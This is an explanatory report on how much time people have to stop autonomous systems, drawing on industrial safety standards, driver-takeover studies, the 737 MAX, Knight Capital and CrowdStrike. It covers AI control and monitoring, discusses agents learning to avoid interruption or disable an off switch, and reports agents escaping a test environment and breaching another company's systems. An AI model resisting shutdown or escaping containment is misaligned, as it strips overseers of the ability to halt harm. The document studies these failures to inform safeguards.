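# Autonomous actions too fast to stop: interruption windows and the safeguards that must replace them

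## When is there time to stop an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person approving each action. Examples include chemical plant controllers, trading programs and the newer AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser, a database or a bank account. Safety plans for these systems usually include a person who can switch them off. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk AI be able to halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. But a stop only helps if it comes early enough. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that as AI systems start to act on the physical world, a command that arrives a few seconds late may come after the damage is done.

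Consequence tempo is how quickly an action's effects become harmful and impossible to undo. The phrase has no settled definition, and writers on AI oversight mostly describe the problem without naming it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for instance, warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions. Tempo depends on the action and its setting as much as on the software, so the same agent has a faster tempo when it wires money than when it drafts a contract.

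Three further terms make tempo measurable. The point of no return is the moment after which stopping the system no longer prevents the harm. The interruption window runs from the first usable warning to the point of no return. Stopping time runs from that warning until a stop takes effect, and includes the time needed to diagnose the problem, decide on a stop, authorise it, send the command and halt the system.

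### The timing test

Stopping a system prevents the harm only if the stop takes less time than the interruption window, which is the time between the warning and the point of no return. If the warning comes at time *w*, the point of no return is at time *n*, and stopping takes *s*, then the stop works only if *s* < *n* − *w*. If the warning comes after the point of no return, the window is negative and even an instant stop would be too late.

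A warning is usable when it reaches a person or device able to act on it and provides enough information to act. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes the main standards for industrial safety electronics, gives an example of a warning that fails this test. In guidance for process plants that it has since replaced, IEC (2003) considered protecting a vessel from overpressure with both a pressure sensor and a liquid-level sensor. The vessel may already have exceeded its pressure limit by the time the level sensor registers anything. Under the same guidance, a plant could count an operator's response to an alarm as protection only if it had written down the response, trained the operator and left enough time to carry it out.

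Warning time for AI agents is often measured in steps instead of seconds. Perez cites work by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor caught 94.7% of an agent's violations before they happened, with an average of 3.7 steps of warning. That is nearly four minutes if each step takes a minute, but less than two seconds if each takes half a second.

Stopping time is just as slippery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) breaks an intervention into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and adds that these can overlap: an automatic limit or a precautionary shutdown can act on a warning before anyone understands the underlying problem. That shortens the stop, presumably at the price of some needless ones. Where people do have to understand first, their time is not a constant. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses the term "time-to-review-and-patch" for the period in which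 AI monitors have correctly flagged a problem and staff have not yet dealt with it. The agents keep working throughout, so the company has in effect handed them control without meaning to. A surge of flags can swamp the reviewers and lengthen the delay, which means that a stopping time measured in a quiet drill will probably flatter the real one. (The next section takes up how long people actually need.)

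### Harm at one moment and harm that accumulates

Suppose a company's software agent sends a payment that becomes final after 30 seconds. Fraud monitoring raises a warning 5 seconds after the payment is sent, which leaves an interruption window of 25 seconds. The staff on duty need 90 seconds to read the alert, agree that something is wrong and cancel, so the cancellation comes 65 seconds too late and the company loses the whole sum.

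Working twice as fast would not save any of it. Perfect detection would not either, because a warning at the instant of sending widens the window to only 30 seconds, a third of what the staff need. Harm that happens at one moment is all or nothing. The staff save everything if they stop the system in under 25 seconds and nothing if they take longer, so an improvement that still leaves the stopping time longer than the window does not make the system safer.

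Suppose an agent with a faulty instruction begins deleting a table of 30,000 records at 50 a second, and no backup exists. The warning comes after 60 seconds, when 3,000 records are already gone. Stopping the agent takes another 240 seconds, during which it deletes 12,000 more. The company loses 15,000 records, half the table. Without a stop, the table would have been empty after ten minutes.

Did the stop come in time? That depends on which harm one has in mind, because each harm has its own point of no return:

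- If the harm is losing any record at all, the point of no return is the first deletion, a full minute before the warning. There is no window.
- If the company can rebuild up to 10,000 records from paper files but no more, the point of no return comes at 200 seconds. The window is 140 seconds and a 240-second stop misses it.
- If the harm is losing the entire table, the point of no return comes at 600 seconds. The window is 540 seconds and the stop succeeds with five minutes to spare.

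A claim that operators "can stop the system in time" means little unless it specifies the loss they are trying to prevent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* makes the general point that stopping the source of harm may prevent further damage without undoing the damage already done.

For accumulating harm the loss is the rate multiplied by the sum of the time to the warning and the stopping time, up to the point where nothing remains to destroy. Every second matters equally. Cutting the stopping time from 240 seconds to 120 saves 6,000 records, whereas halving the staff's response time in the payment case saved nothing. (Slowing the deletions would help too, and a later section deals with enforced limits of that kind.)

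Many real cases would mix the two patterns. Suppose the payment agent keeps sending one transfer every ten seconds, and the staff's command at 95 seconds halts the agent and cancels every transfer that is not yet final. The command is too late for the seven transfers sent in the first minute, but it recovers the three sent at 70, 80 and 90 seconds. Each payment is a single-moment harm, but the harm accumulates across payments, so a stop that comes too late for the payment that set off the alarm can still cancel recent payments and prevent further ones.

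### Process safety time and the fault-tolerant time interval

Chemical plants and carmakers had this problem before AI agents did, and their standards contain a version of the timing test.

In plants and factories, the time available to intervene is called process safety time. Analog Devices' guide *The Importance of Time* uses the definition from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which is the period between a failure that could lead to a hazardous event and the time by which corrective action must be complete. In the guide's example, a motor speeds up past its safe limit, a separate safety system detects this and cuts the torque, and the motor comes to rest. The time from crossing the limit to standstill must be less than the process safety time, preferably with some margin because brakes wear out.

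IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, defines process safety time slightly differently. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), it runs from the failure to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did nothing. Under the standard, this time depends only on the process, so a faster safety system does not lengthen it. The safety function must also finish early enough to allow for process lag, such as the time a hot vessel takes to cool once the coolant is flowing. If the vessel cools slowly, the last useful moment to act, which corresponds to the point of no return, can fall well before the hazardous event. Software has lags too, because halting an agent does not empty a queue of instructions it has already passed to another system.

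Both definitions measure time from the failure, while the interruption window starts at the warning. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, relates the two. Process safety time equals the time to trip plus the available response time, where the trip is the reading at which the automatic shutdown begins. If the failure is the sending of the bad payment, its 30 seconds consist of 5 seconds before the warning and 25 after it. Either starting point works if used consistently. A team that takes 28 seconds to cancel the payment will miss the deadline, because it starts when the warning comes at 5 seconds and finishes at 33. Comparing its 28 seconds with the full 30 would wrongly suggest that it had enough time.

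Stopping a system takes time even when no person is involved. PTQ gives typical response times of 5 to 40 seconds for sensing a temperature, and about half a second to two seconds per inch of valve size for closing a shutdown valve. At the slow end, an automatic stop on a twelve-inch line takes around a minute. Engineers allow for this when they choose the trip point. IEC advised setting it outside the normal operating range and below the hazardous value, with an allowance for the system's response time. Engineers also work out how quickly and completely the flow must stop to prevent the hazard. In one heating process, cutting steam flow below 10% within a minute may be enough, while another process needs a tight shut-off in a few seconds.

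ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault in the vehicle's electronics to a possible hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*). According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the fault handling time must be shorter than this interval. It consists of detection time plus reaction time and ends when the vehicle reaches a safe state. Spreading a function over many components adds delay, and moving it into one central computer removes some of that delay but creates a single point of failure.

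| Measure | Clock starts | Clock ends | What must fit inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption window | First usable warning | Point of no return | Stopping time |
| Process safety time (IEC 61511) | Failure in the process or its controls | Hazardous event, if the safety function does nothing | Detection, action and process lag |
| Fault-tolerant time interval (ISO 26262) | Fault in the vehicle's electronics | Earliest possible hazardous event | Detection and reaction |

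These fields plan for the worst case, and AI operators would do well to do the same. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, an industry body's short definition, notes that the safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. Analog Devices describes a standard for industrial networks under which engineers add up the maximum guaranteed delays and use measurements only to check that the sum is plausible. An average response time is the wrong figure to compare with a window, because a team that averages 20 seconds could still miss the payment's 25-second window fairly often.

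The calculation itself carries over to AI agents. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) applied the automotive intervals to cyberattacks, timing a prototype from the start of an attack to its detection and then to a safe state. Restarting software in fresh containers, one part of the automatic reaction, took at most 1,710 milliseconds.

Finding the point of no return is harder. In a plant or on a railway, it can be worked out largely from physics. Perez observes that no rule can shorten the time a train physically needs to brake, so regulators set speed limits, headways and braking standards that ensure trains can stop in time. Robot designers similarly calculate the distance needed for a safe stop. They assume that a person walks at up to 1.6 metres a second, so if a robot needed half a second to stop, its scanner would have to detect the person at least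 0.8 metres before the danger zone.

Even in cars, according to Jones and colleagues, engineers can record when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins and the interval ends. They propose injecting faults, scoring the danger from 0 to 100 using speed, distance and road conditions, and taking the shortest time in which the score crosses a set threshold. Engineers could do the same for an AI agent with access to payments, because a bank's rules fix when a transfer becomes final. It is much less clear how to measure the interval when an agent leaks a password, because nobody knows in advance how soon a thief will use it.

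### What approval, supervision and review assume about time

People can oversee an autonomous system before, during or after its actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for AI in software security, uses the customary labels: a person *in* the loop approves each action, a person *on* the loop monitors a stream of actions, and a person *out of* the loop receives a summary afterwards.

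Approval before each action doesn't require people to act quickly. The system prepares the action and waits, and the length of the wait is the approval latency. But the action must be able to wait, or the system must be able to hold it for a limited time and abort if no authorisation comes, as the Modern War Institute recommends for high-stakes military actions. Approval would have worked for the invented payment, because the same staff could have taken the same 90 seconds before sending it, and the only loss would have been a short delay. Approval works badly when delay is itself the danger. Ghanem's examples are throttling a burst of logins with stolen passwords and quarantining a computer that is leaking data.

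Waiting also costs money, and firms that find it too expensive will be tempted to require fewer approvals. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding only the planned actions that depend on the result of the one awaiting approval, letting the rest continue, and rechecking the held actions against current data before they run. For approval to be useful, the pause must also be long enough for the reviewer to read what they are approving. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) argues that developers must have enough information to understand a decision and a real opportunity to influence it.

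The timing test matters most when a person watches a system act and has the power to intervene. This supervision protects against a given harm only if stopping time is shorter than the window for that harm. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a case documented by the security firm CrowdStrike, in which an intruder moved from one computer to another inside a network in 27 seconds. Nobody could notice, evaluate, escalate and act in that time. The figure is second-hand and shows only that such short windows exist, not how common they are.

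Reviewing an action afterwards works only if someone can undo the harm, or if the organisation can live with it and wants to prevent the next one. That is fine for changes to a draft document. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* correctly notes that reviewing an agent's finished work is not always equivalent to intervening before its consequential decisions take effect. *AI Agents Under EU Law* goes further, arguing that irreversible actions require real-time mechanisms. Its examples include both confirmation prompts and undo functions, a slightly awkward grouping because a prompt delays the action until a person answers, while an undo function only helps if the person uses it before the effects become permanent.

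Ghanem offers a number for choosing between these arrangements. His time-criticality ratio is the decision window divided by the time a competent person needs to review the action. Below 1, approval of each action is unavailable, and the choice lies between letting the system act alone within limits that an accountable person has set in advance and not automating the action at all. If reviewing the alert takes up all of the staff's 90 seconds, the invented payment scores 25/90, or about 0.28. (Confusingly, Ghanem's assignment table calls time-criticality "high" when the window is shorter than the review, which is when the ratio is low.)

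The ratio is a useful first filter, but a ratio above 1 does not show that a stop will work, because it includes only review time. A 100-second window and a 90-second review give a ratio of 1.11, but the stop still fails if relaying the command and halting the system take another 20 seconds. To cover this gap, Ghanem separately requires a tested halt that people can exercise within what he calls the "consequence horizon", with the time taken recorded in drills.

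For actions with short windows, Ghanem prescribes a real-time veto along with the advance limits. But if the window is shorter than a competent review, an informed veto comes too late to stop the action that prompted it. It can only stop the actions that follow, as in the stream of payments.

### Accepting a stop and stopping in time

Whether there is time to stop a system is easy to confuse with how stopping it affects what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies the second question for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. Going out therefore earns only about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. In a worse case, an agent might learn to disable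 its off switch.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible, roughly, if interruptions do not teach it to avoid or seek them. It proves that some standard learning algorithms already have this property and that others need only a small change. The analysis starts after someone has pressed the button. The paper says that its probabilities do not model whether a person presses it, and the definition does not cover whether the press comes soon enough. Early in learning, the scheme keeps the chance of interruption at each step below 1 so that the agent continues to explore, then raises it towards 1. At a chance of one half, a pressed button takes two steps on average to work, and the stopping time should include those steps.

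This sort of interruptibility is still worth having, because an agent that resists its off switch can make stopping time arbitrarily long. But it doesn't widen the interruption window. Even if the payment agent obeyed every command instantly, the staff's cancellation would still reach it 65 seconds after the money had gone.

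## How long do people take to notice, decide and stop?

The 90 seconds that the staff needed to cancel the payment was an invented figure. Measured or officially assumed times exist for a few jobs and range from under a second to tens of minutes.

To stop a system, a person must notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Researchers seldom time understanding and deciding separately, because they can't see when a person understands something. They time visible actions instead, such as a glance at the road, a hand on the wheel or a foot on the brake.

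Most measurements come from automated driving. A conditionally automated car drives itself within certain limits, so the driver can read or watch a film. When it reaches a limit, such as missing lane markings, it issues a takeover request and the driver has to resume control.

### How quickly drivers take the wheel

In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. An alert sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers record how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average times from 129 such studies. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

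Much of that range comes from the set-up. Participants who had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while the slowest group took about 20 seconds of a 60-second countdown. People tend to take longer when they have more time, so Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to intervene quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers who were slow on average in a relaxed scenario may have been able to respond faster.

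The same analysis compared pairs of conditions within studies:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a video | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
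| Alert by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of alert are each based on five or fewer studies. Much of the delay is physical. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, moving the arms from another task back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the alert.

The averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, and groups with a higher average also vary more. In one study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower would need about 8 seconds, more than the 7 seconds that researchers commonly allow. The scenario was not urgent, so some of these drivers may not have hurried.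 In some simulator studies, a few participants never responded.

Times measured in real cars are different again. In a systematic review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were presumably testing the cars and watching the road, so the average is probably a poor guide to how long a driver writing an email would take.

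### How long before they drive well

A driver may touch the brake before understanding the traffic situation. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016), in *Is take-over time all that matters?*, tested this with 79 people in a simulator. While the car drove itself, some wrote an email, read a news text or watched a video, and a control group had no other task. All of them then had to take over in four non-critical situations.

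The distracted drivers got their hands back on the wheel as quickly as the control group, and they began to steer or brake almost as quickly. But those who had been reading or watching a video then strayed about 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane. Zeeb and colleagues suggest that returning to the controls is close to a reflex, while distraction impairs the driver's grasp of the situation. The difference was small and the scenarios were gentle, but timing only how quickly drivers took the wheel would have missed it.

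Drivers taking over from automation in *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and Lai, 2014) needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of their lane position at 70 miles an hour, according to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, produced for a British driverless-car project. At that speed, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. The study compared handovers at regular intervals with handovers triggered when drivers had looked away from the road for some time.

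Another simulator study, *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found a much shorter recovery time for steering. It compared successive time windows after the takeover, and the variation in steering levelled off from the window that began at 8 seconds. The drivers' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was still changing at 12 seconds. Recovery time depends heavily on what counts as recovered, so a single figure would be misleading.

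Liang and colleagues approach the problem from the designer's side. They divide the time that a car gives its driver, called the time budget, into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel beyond a small angle or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. The buffer is the time the driver has left after that input. Across ten studies, Liang and colleagues calculated the buffer by subtracting the takeover time from the time budget the researchers recommended. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

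The 6 seconds is what remains of time budgets that different researchers recommended for different reasons, not a measured recovery time. In the individual studies, the remainder ranges from about 4 seconds to about 12. In a more direct test of 3, 4, 5 and 6-second buffers in the same review, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

For a stop control, the equivalent of the buffer depends on what the person has to do. If pressing a button halts everything, the person doesn't need to exercise skilled control afterwards. But if they have to take over a half-finished database migration from a software agent, most of the work comes after the click, and a measurement that ends there will leave it out.

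### Why plant operators get minutes

Engineers in nuclear and chemical plants allow operators far more time to respond than drivers get. The American nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets criteria for when a plant may rely on an operator to perform a safety action during an accident. It allows time, measured in minutes, to diagnose the event and more time to carry out the action. If the accident would require action sooner than that, the design needs automatic protection instead.

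Process plants have a comparable convention for the alarm responses that IEC's guidance let them count as protection. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, puts a number on what such a response is worth. For a simple, well-documented action with clear indications and ten minutes to perform it, the suggested assumption is that the operator fails about one time in ten. (What happens to the risk calculation when the operator's response drops out is a matter for a later section.)

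Operators are allowed ten minutes, while a driver brakes in under three seconds, partly because the driver's task is familiar and there are only a few things to do. An operator facing a high-pressure alarm may have to work out which of several faults caused it, and operating the wrong valve can make matters worse. The ten minutes is also a design allowance, meant to be long enough for nearly everyone on a bad day, whereas Zhang and colleagues report the average time people took.

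Most supervision of AI agents resembles the plant case more than the car case. A person who sees an alert that an agent is exporting customer records has to find out whether someone asked for the export. There is no reason to expect this check to take only 2.7 seconds, so operators of such systems should not use the driving figures to estimate it.

### The reactions that Boeing assumed

A safety assessment can rely on an assumed reaction time that nobody has tested under realistic conditions, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. Each cockpit had switches that cut off the electric motor MCAS used to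 move the tail.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumptions behind the design of MCAS. Boeing had assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and immediately counter it with the normal controls. Boeing checked this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would.

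But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. A false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in Boeing's tests therefore faced only one of the several problems that the accident crews had to handle at once. The Board recommended that safety assessments consider every alert a failure would produce and how those alerts would affect pilots' responses.

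According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. In the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary timeline, the first officer called for the cut-off switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the tail. The diagnosis was right, but it took nearly nine times as long as the guidance assumed, amid warnings that suggested several different problems.

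After the first officer reported that trimming by hand was not working, the crew later restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Even a correct stop did not end the emergency, because it left the pilots with an aircraft already badly out of trim, which is the problem a takeover buffer is supposed to cover.

The case is directly relevant to drills for AI systems. A drill with one clear alert that everyone understands will time only the last part of a stop. A more realistic drill would reproduce the whole failure, including the irrelevant alarms and the dashboards that contradict each other.

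### How people supervise AI agents

The material available on AI agents includes nothing as careful as the takeover studies. Most of the evidence is usage data from developers, which shows how often people approve or interrupt but not how many seconds they need.

Coding agents commonly ask permission before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic measured how users of its own coding agent, Claude Code, respond to these requests, and reported in 2026 that they approve 93% of them. As far as is known, no outsider has audited the figure. Users may approve this many even if they read carefully, because most requests may be harmless. Finding out whether they read the requests or approve them out of habit would require mixing harmful requests in with ordinary ones and counting how many of the harmful ones users refuse.

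Many users stop approving actions one at a time. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found in its own data that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows each user message) compared with 5% for newer users.

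Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That interpretation is plausible, and the change may well be a better use of attention. But users then have to stop the agent within the interruption window, and the interruption counts don't show whether they do. An interruption may add a missing detail or correct a misunderstanding, and it may come after the command has run.

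Some organisations let agents do less before a person intervenes. TinyFish, a company with an online magazine about AI agents, cites a field study of 86 agent systems in commercial use, 68% of which ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. The figure is second-hand, and it doesn't show how long the agents ran, because ten steps can take two seconds or an hour.

Outsiders have run few experiments. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a language-model agent on everyday tasks. The agent drew up a plan, and participants could take part in both planning and execution. Their involvement could help, but they also trusted plausible plans that were wrong. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking. The experiment did not test whether anyone could halt a fast agent in time.

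In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of studies from aviation and other fields, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention.

Suppose a proper review takes 90 seconds and an agent makes 40 requests an hour. Reviewing them all takes the full hour. If the same person supervises a second agent with the same workload, they have to spend half as long on each request, let the queue grow or turn on automatic approval. All three can look like efficient supervision in an approval log.

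Noticing a problem can also take longer than all the other steps combined. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. According to TinyFish, security software registered signals but scored them as minor and alerted nobody. The response team cut off the agents' access about 105 hours after they first gained full control of a machine outside the test environment.

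Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The driving and cockpit evidence illustrates why, since the person also has to notice the problem, understand it and still have enough time to act.

### Stop controls that nobody uses

So far the delays have been finite. But a person may see the danger, have a working control within reach and not use it.

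Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. As Perez recounts from press reports, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Two briefly tried to pull him free, then walked away. About twenty minutes passed before anyone phoned for help. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

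An escalator button is about as simple as a stop control can be. Pressing it takes no password, technical knowledge or permission, so this case differs from those in which people lack the authority or access to stop a system. We can't tell from one death why nobody pressed it. Perez cites research on video footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so indifference is not the normal reaction. Perhaps the riders didn't think of the button, or thought pressing it was somebody else's job.

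Airline pilots often continue landings that explicit rules require them to abandon, despite having the training and authority to stop. An approach to landing is unstable when the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high at a set point close to the runway. Airlines generally require the crew to abandon such an approach and climb away for another attempt, which is called a go-around. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that studies aviation safety, found in its go-around project (2017) that about 3 to 4% of approaches were unstable and that crews continued to land in about 97% of those.

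A figure like that reflects pilots' incentives rather than slow reactions. Most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, so a pilot who continues usually turns out to have been right, while one who goes around uses fuel, delays the passengers and takes on the smaller risks of another circuit. Supervisors of AI agents face similar incentives. The agent is usually right, a needless halt annoys colleagues, and reports don't record the disasters that good halts prevented.

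Planners need to know both how long stopping takes and how likely someone is to use the control at all. If *p* is the probability that someone uses it, and *q* is the probability that the stop then comes in time, the chance of preventing the harm is *p* × *q*. A team that meets the deadline in 95% of its drills has measured *q*, because everyone in a drill has come to press the button and *p* is close to 1. If the staff would hesitate past the deadline in half of real cases, the chance of preventing the harm is about 48%.

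### Can training or better displays shorten the delay?

One reply is that human delay is a design problem, and that people will respond faster with practice, clearer alerts and fewer interruptions.

In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers took over about a second faster on their second attempt than on their first, and about 1.4 seconds faster when alerted by sound or vibration than by a purely visual signal. Both differences are large relative to the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. We can't add them together, because the studies differ and a driver who already has a loud alert may gain less from practice.

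Practice also probably makes the average response time in the laboratory too short for a rare event. Participants in most of the pooled studies went through several conditions, so many responded to a second or third emergency within an hour or so, while a real driver might go months between requests. One purpose of regular drills is to bring real response times closer to the laboratory average.

Faster reactions are also not always better. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites earlier research in which some displays sped up drivers' reactions but the quality of their actions fell. An alert that halves the time a supervisor takes to reach the control speeds up noticing and acting, but it may not help them understand the problem. When a supervisor has to diagnose a fault, understanding it probably takes most of the time. A display that shows what the agent was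 asked to do, what it did and what it is about to do might help more, but the takeover studies don't test that.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Working with automation can also weaken people's skills. TinyFish cites an observational study at four endoscopy centres, where doctors' detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began working regularly with AI assistance. Other things may have changed over that time, so the study doesn't prove that the AI caused the drop, but it does make it unsafe to assume that a competent supervisor will stay competent.

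Warning people too early may also cause problems. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve at first as the time budget grows, then slowly get worse because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. This is a hypothesis for testing, and the exact shape of the curve is unknown.

Cutting the number of requests seems the most promising change for AI agents. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code to a restricted environment reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use. This figure is also self-reported, and it measures requests rather than mistakes. In the example above, 40 requests an hour would fall to about six, which would take nine or ten minutes to review, so one person could in principle read every request properly. But a reviewer who sees six requests an hour, nearly all of them harmless, may read each one with care or may stop expecting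 to find a problem.

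## How quickly has automated harm become irreversible?

The timing test depends on both how fast people can respond and how fast real systems have done damage. Accident inquiries and incident records provide some evidence of the latter. For each case below, the useful facts are when the first harmful action occurred, when the first warning came, when someone recognised the problem, when a stop took effect, and what nobody could undo afterwards.

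Investigators rarely establish all five. They can usually time the start and the end because machines log them, but often nobody records when someone recognized what was happening.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the router made trades that cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published its account as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

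The router ran on eight servers. In late July, Knight installed new code on them in stages, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, that was designed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled. A change in 2005 had disabled the part that counted completed trades, and nobody had retested the function. The new code reused the switch that had once activated it, so on the eighth server the switch activated the broken function.

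- **8:01 a.m.** An internal system starts sending e-mails that name the router and describe an error. Staff receive 97 of them before the market opens.
- **9:30 a.m.** The market opens. The eighth server keeps sending orders for customers whose orders are already full, and senior staff see a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts.
- **9:30 to about 10:15 a.m.** Technology staff look for the fault while the router goes on trading. In one attempted fix, they remove the new code from the seven servers where it works, which activates the old function on those servers too.
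- **About 10:15 a.m.** Knight stops sending orders. The router has turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Whether Knight had an interruption window depends on whether the e-mails count as a usable warning. The firm had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, but the SEC considered them a potential opportunity to find and fix the fault before the market opened. On that view, Knight had 89 minutes to prevent the whole loss. If the first usable warning was instead the position senior staff saw at the opening, the harm was already under way.

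Knight's positions then grew too fast for anyone watching a screen to keep up. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The monitoring tool didn't display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short. If those positions had built up evenly, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

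Knight's staff seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the fault, and the one attempted repair that the SEC describes made things worse. Disconnecting the router first and looking for the fault afterwards would have been quicker, but the SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight could sell the shares it had bought, but only at the new market prices, which its own orders had helped move. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. Stopping halfway through might not have halved the loss, because the final amount also depended on the cost of getting out of the positions.

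### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside a computer's operating system and regularly receives updates about new threats. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one such update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. A bug in the software that checks updates had let faulty data through, and computers that loaded the data crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it.

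The review doesn't record when anyone at the company realised what was happening, so it is unclear how much of the 78 minutes went on noticing the crashes, how much on tracing them to the update and how much on withdrawing it. The breakdown matters because slow detection is a different problem from slow decision-making.

The update crashed 8.5 million devices, according to a statement in *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call systems failed. The same statement cites an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

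Each computer passed the point of no return when it loaded the faulty file. Withdrawing the update protected computers that came online later, but it did little for those that had already crashed and could not restart properly. Technicians at first had to repair these by hand. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) dates the company's first automated repair techniques to 22 July, three days after the update.

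CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of the company's Windows installations online was more than 97% of the previous week's level by the evening of 24 July, and about 99% on 29 July. Both percentages include computers that never crashed, so technicians must have repaired less than 97% of the 8.5 million crashed computers by 24 July. Recovery to the 99% level took roughly 200 times as long as stopping the faulty update.

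It is unclear how much a faster stop would have helped, because neither the review nor the testimony gives the number of computers that loaded the update each minute. A stop after 39 minutes would have spared about 4 million computers if they loaded it at an even rate, but very few if most of those online loaded it in the first few minutes. CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers in one session, and the risk that a stop would come too late is one argument for staged releases, which a later section covers.

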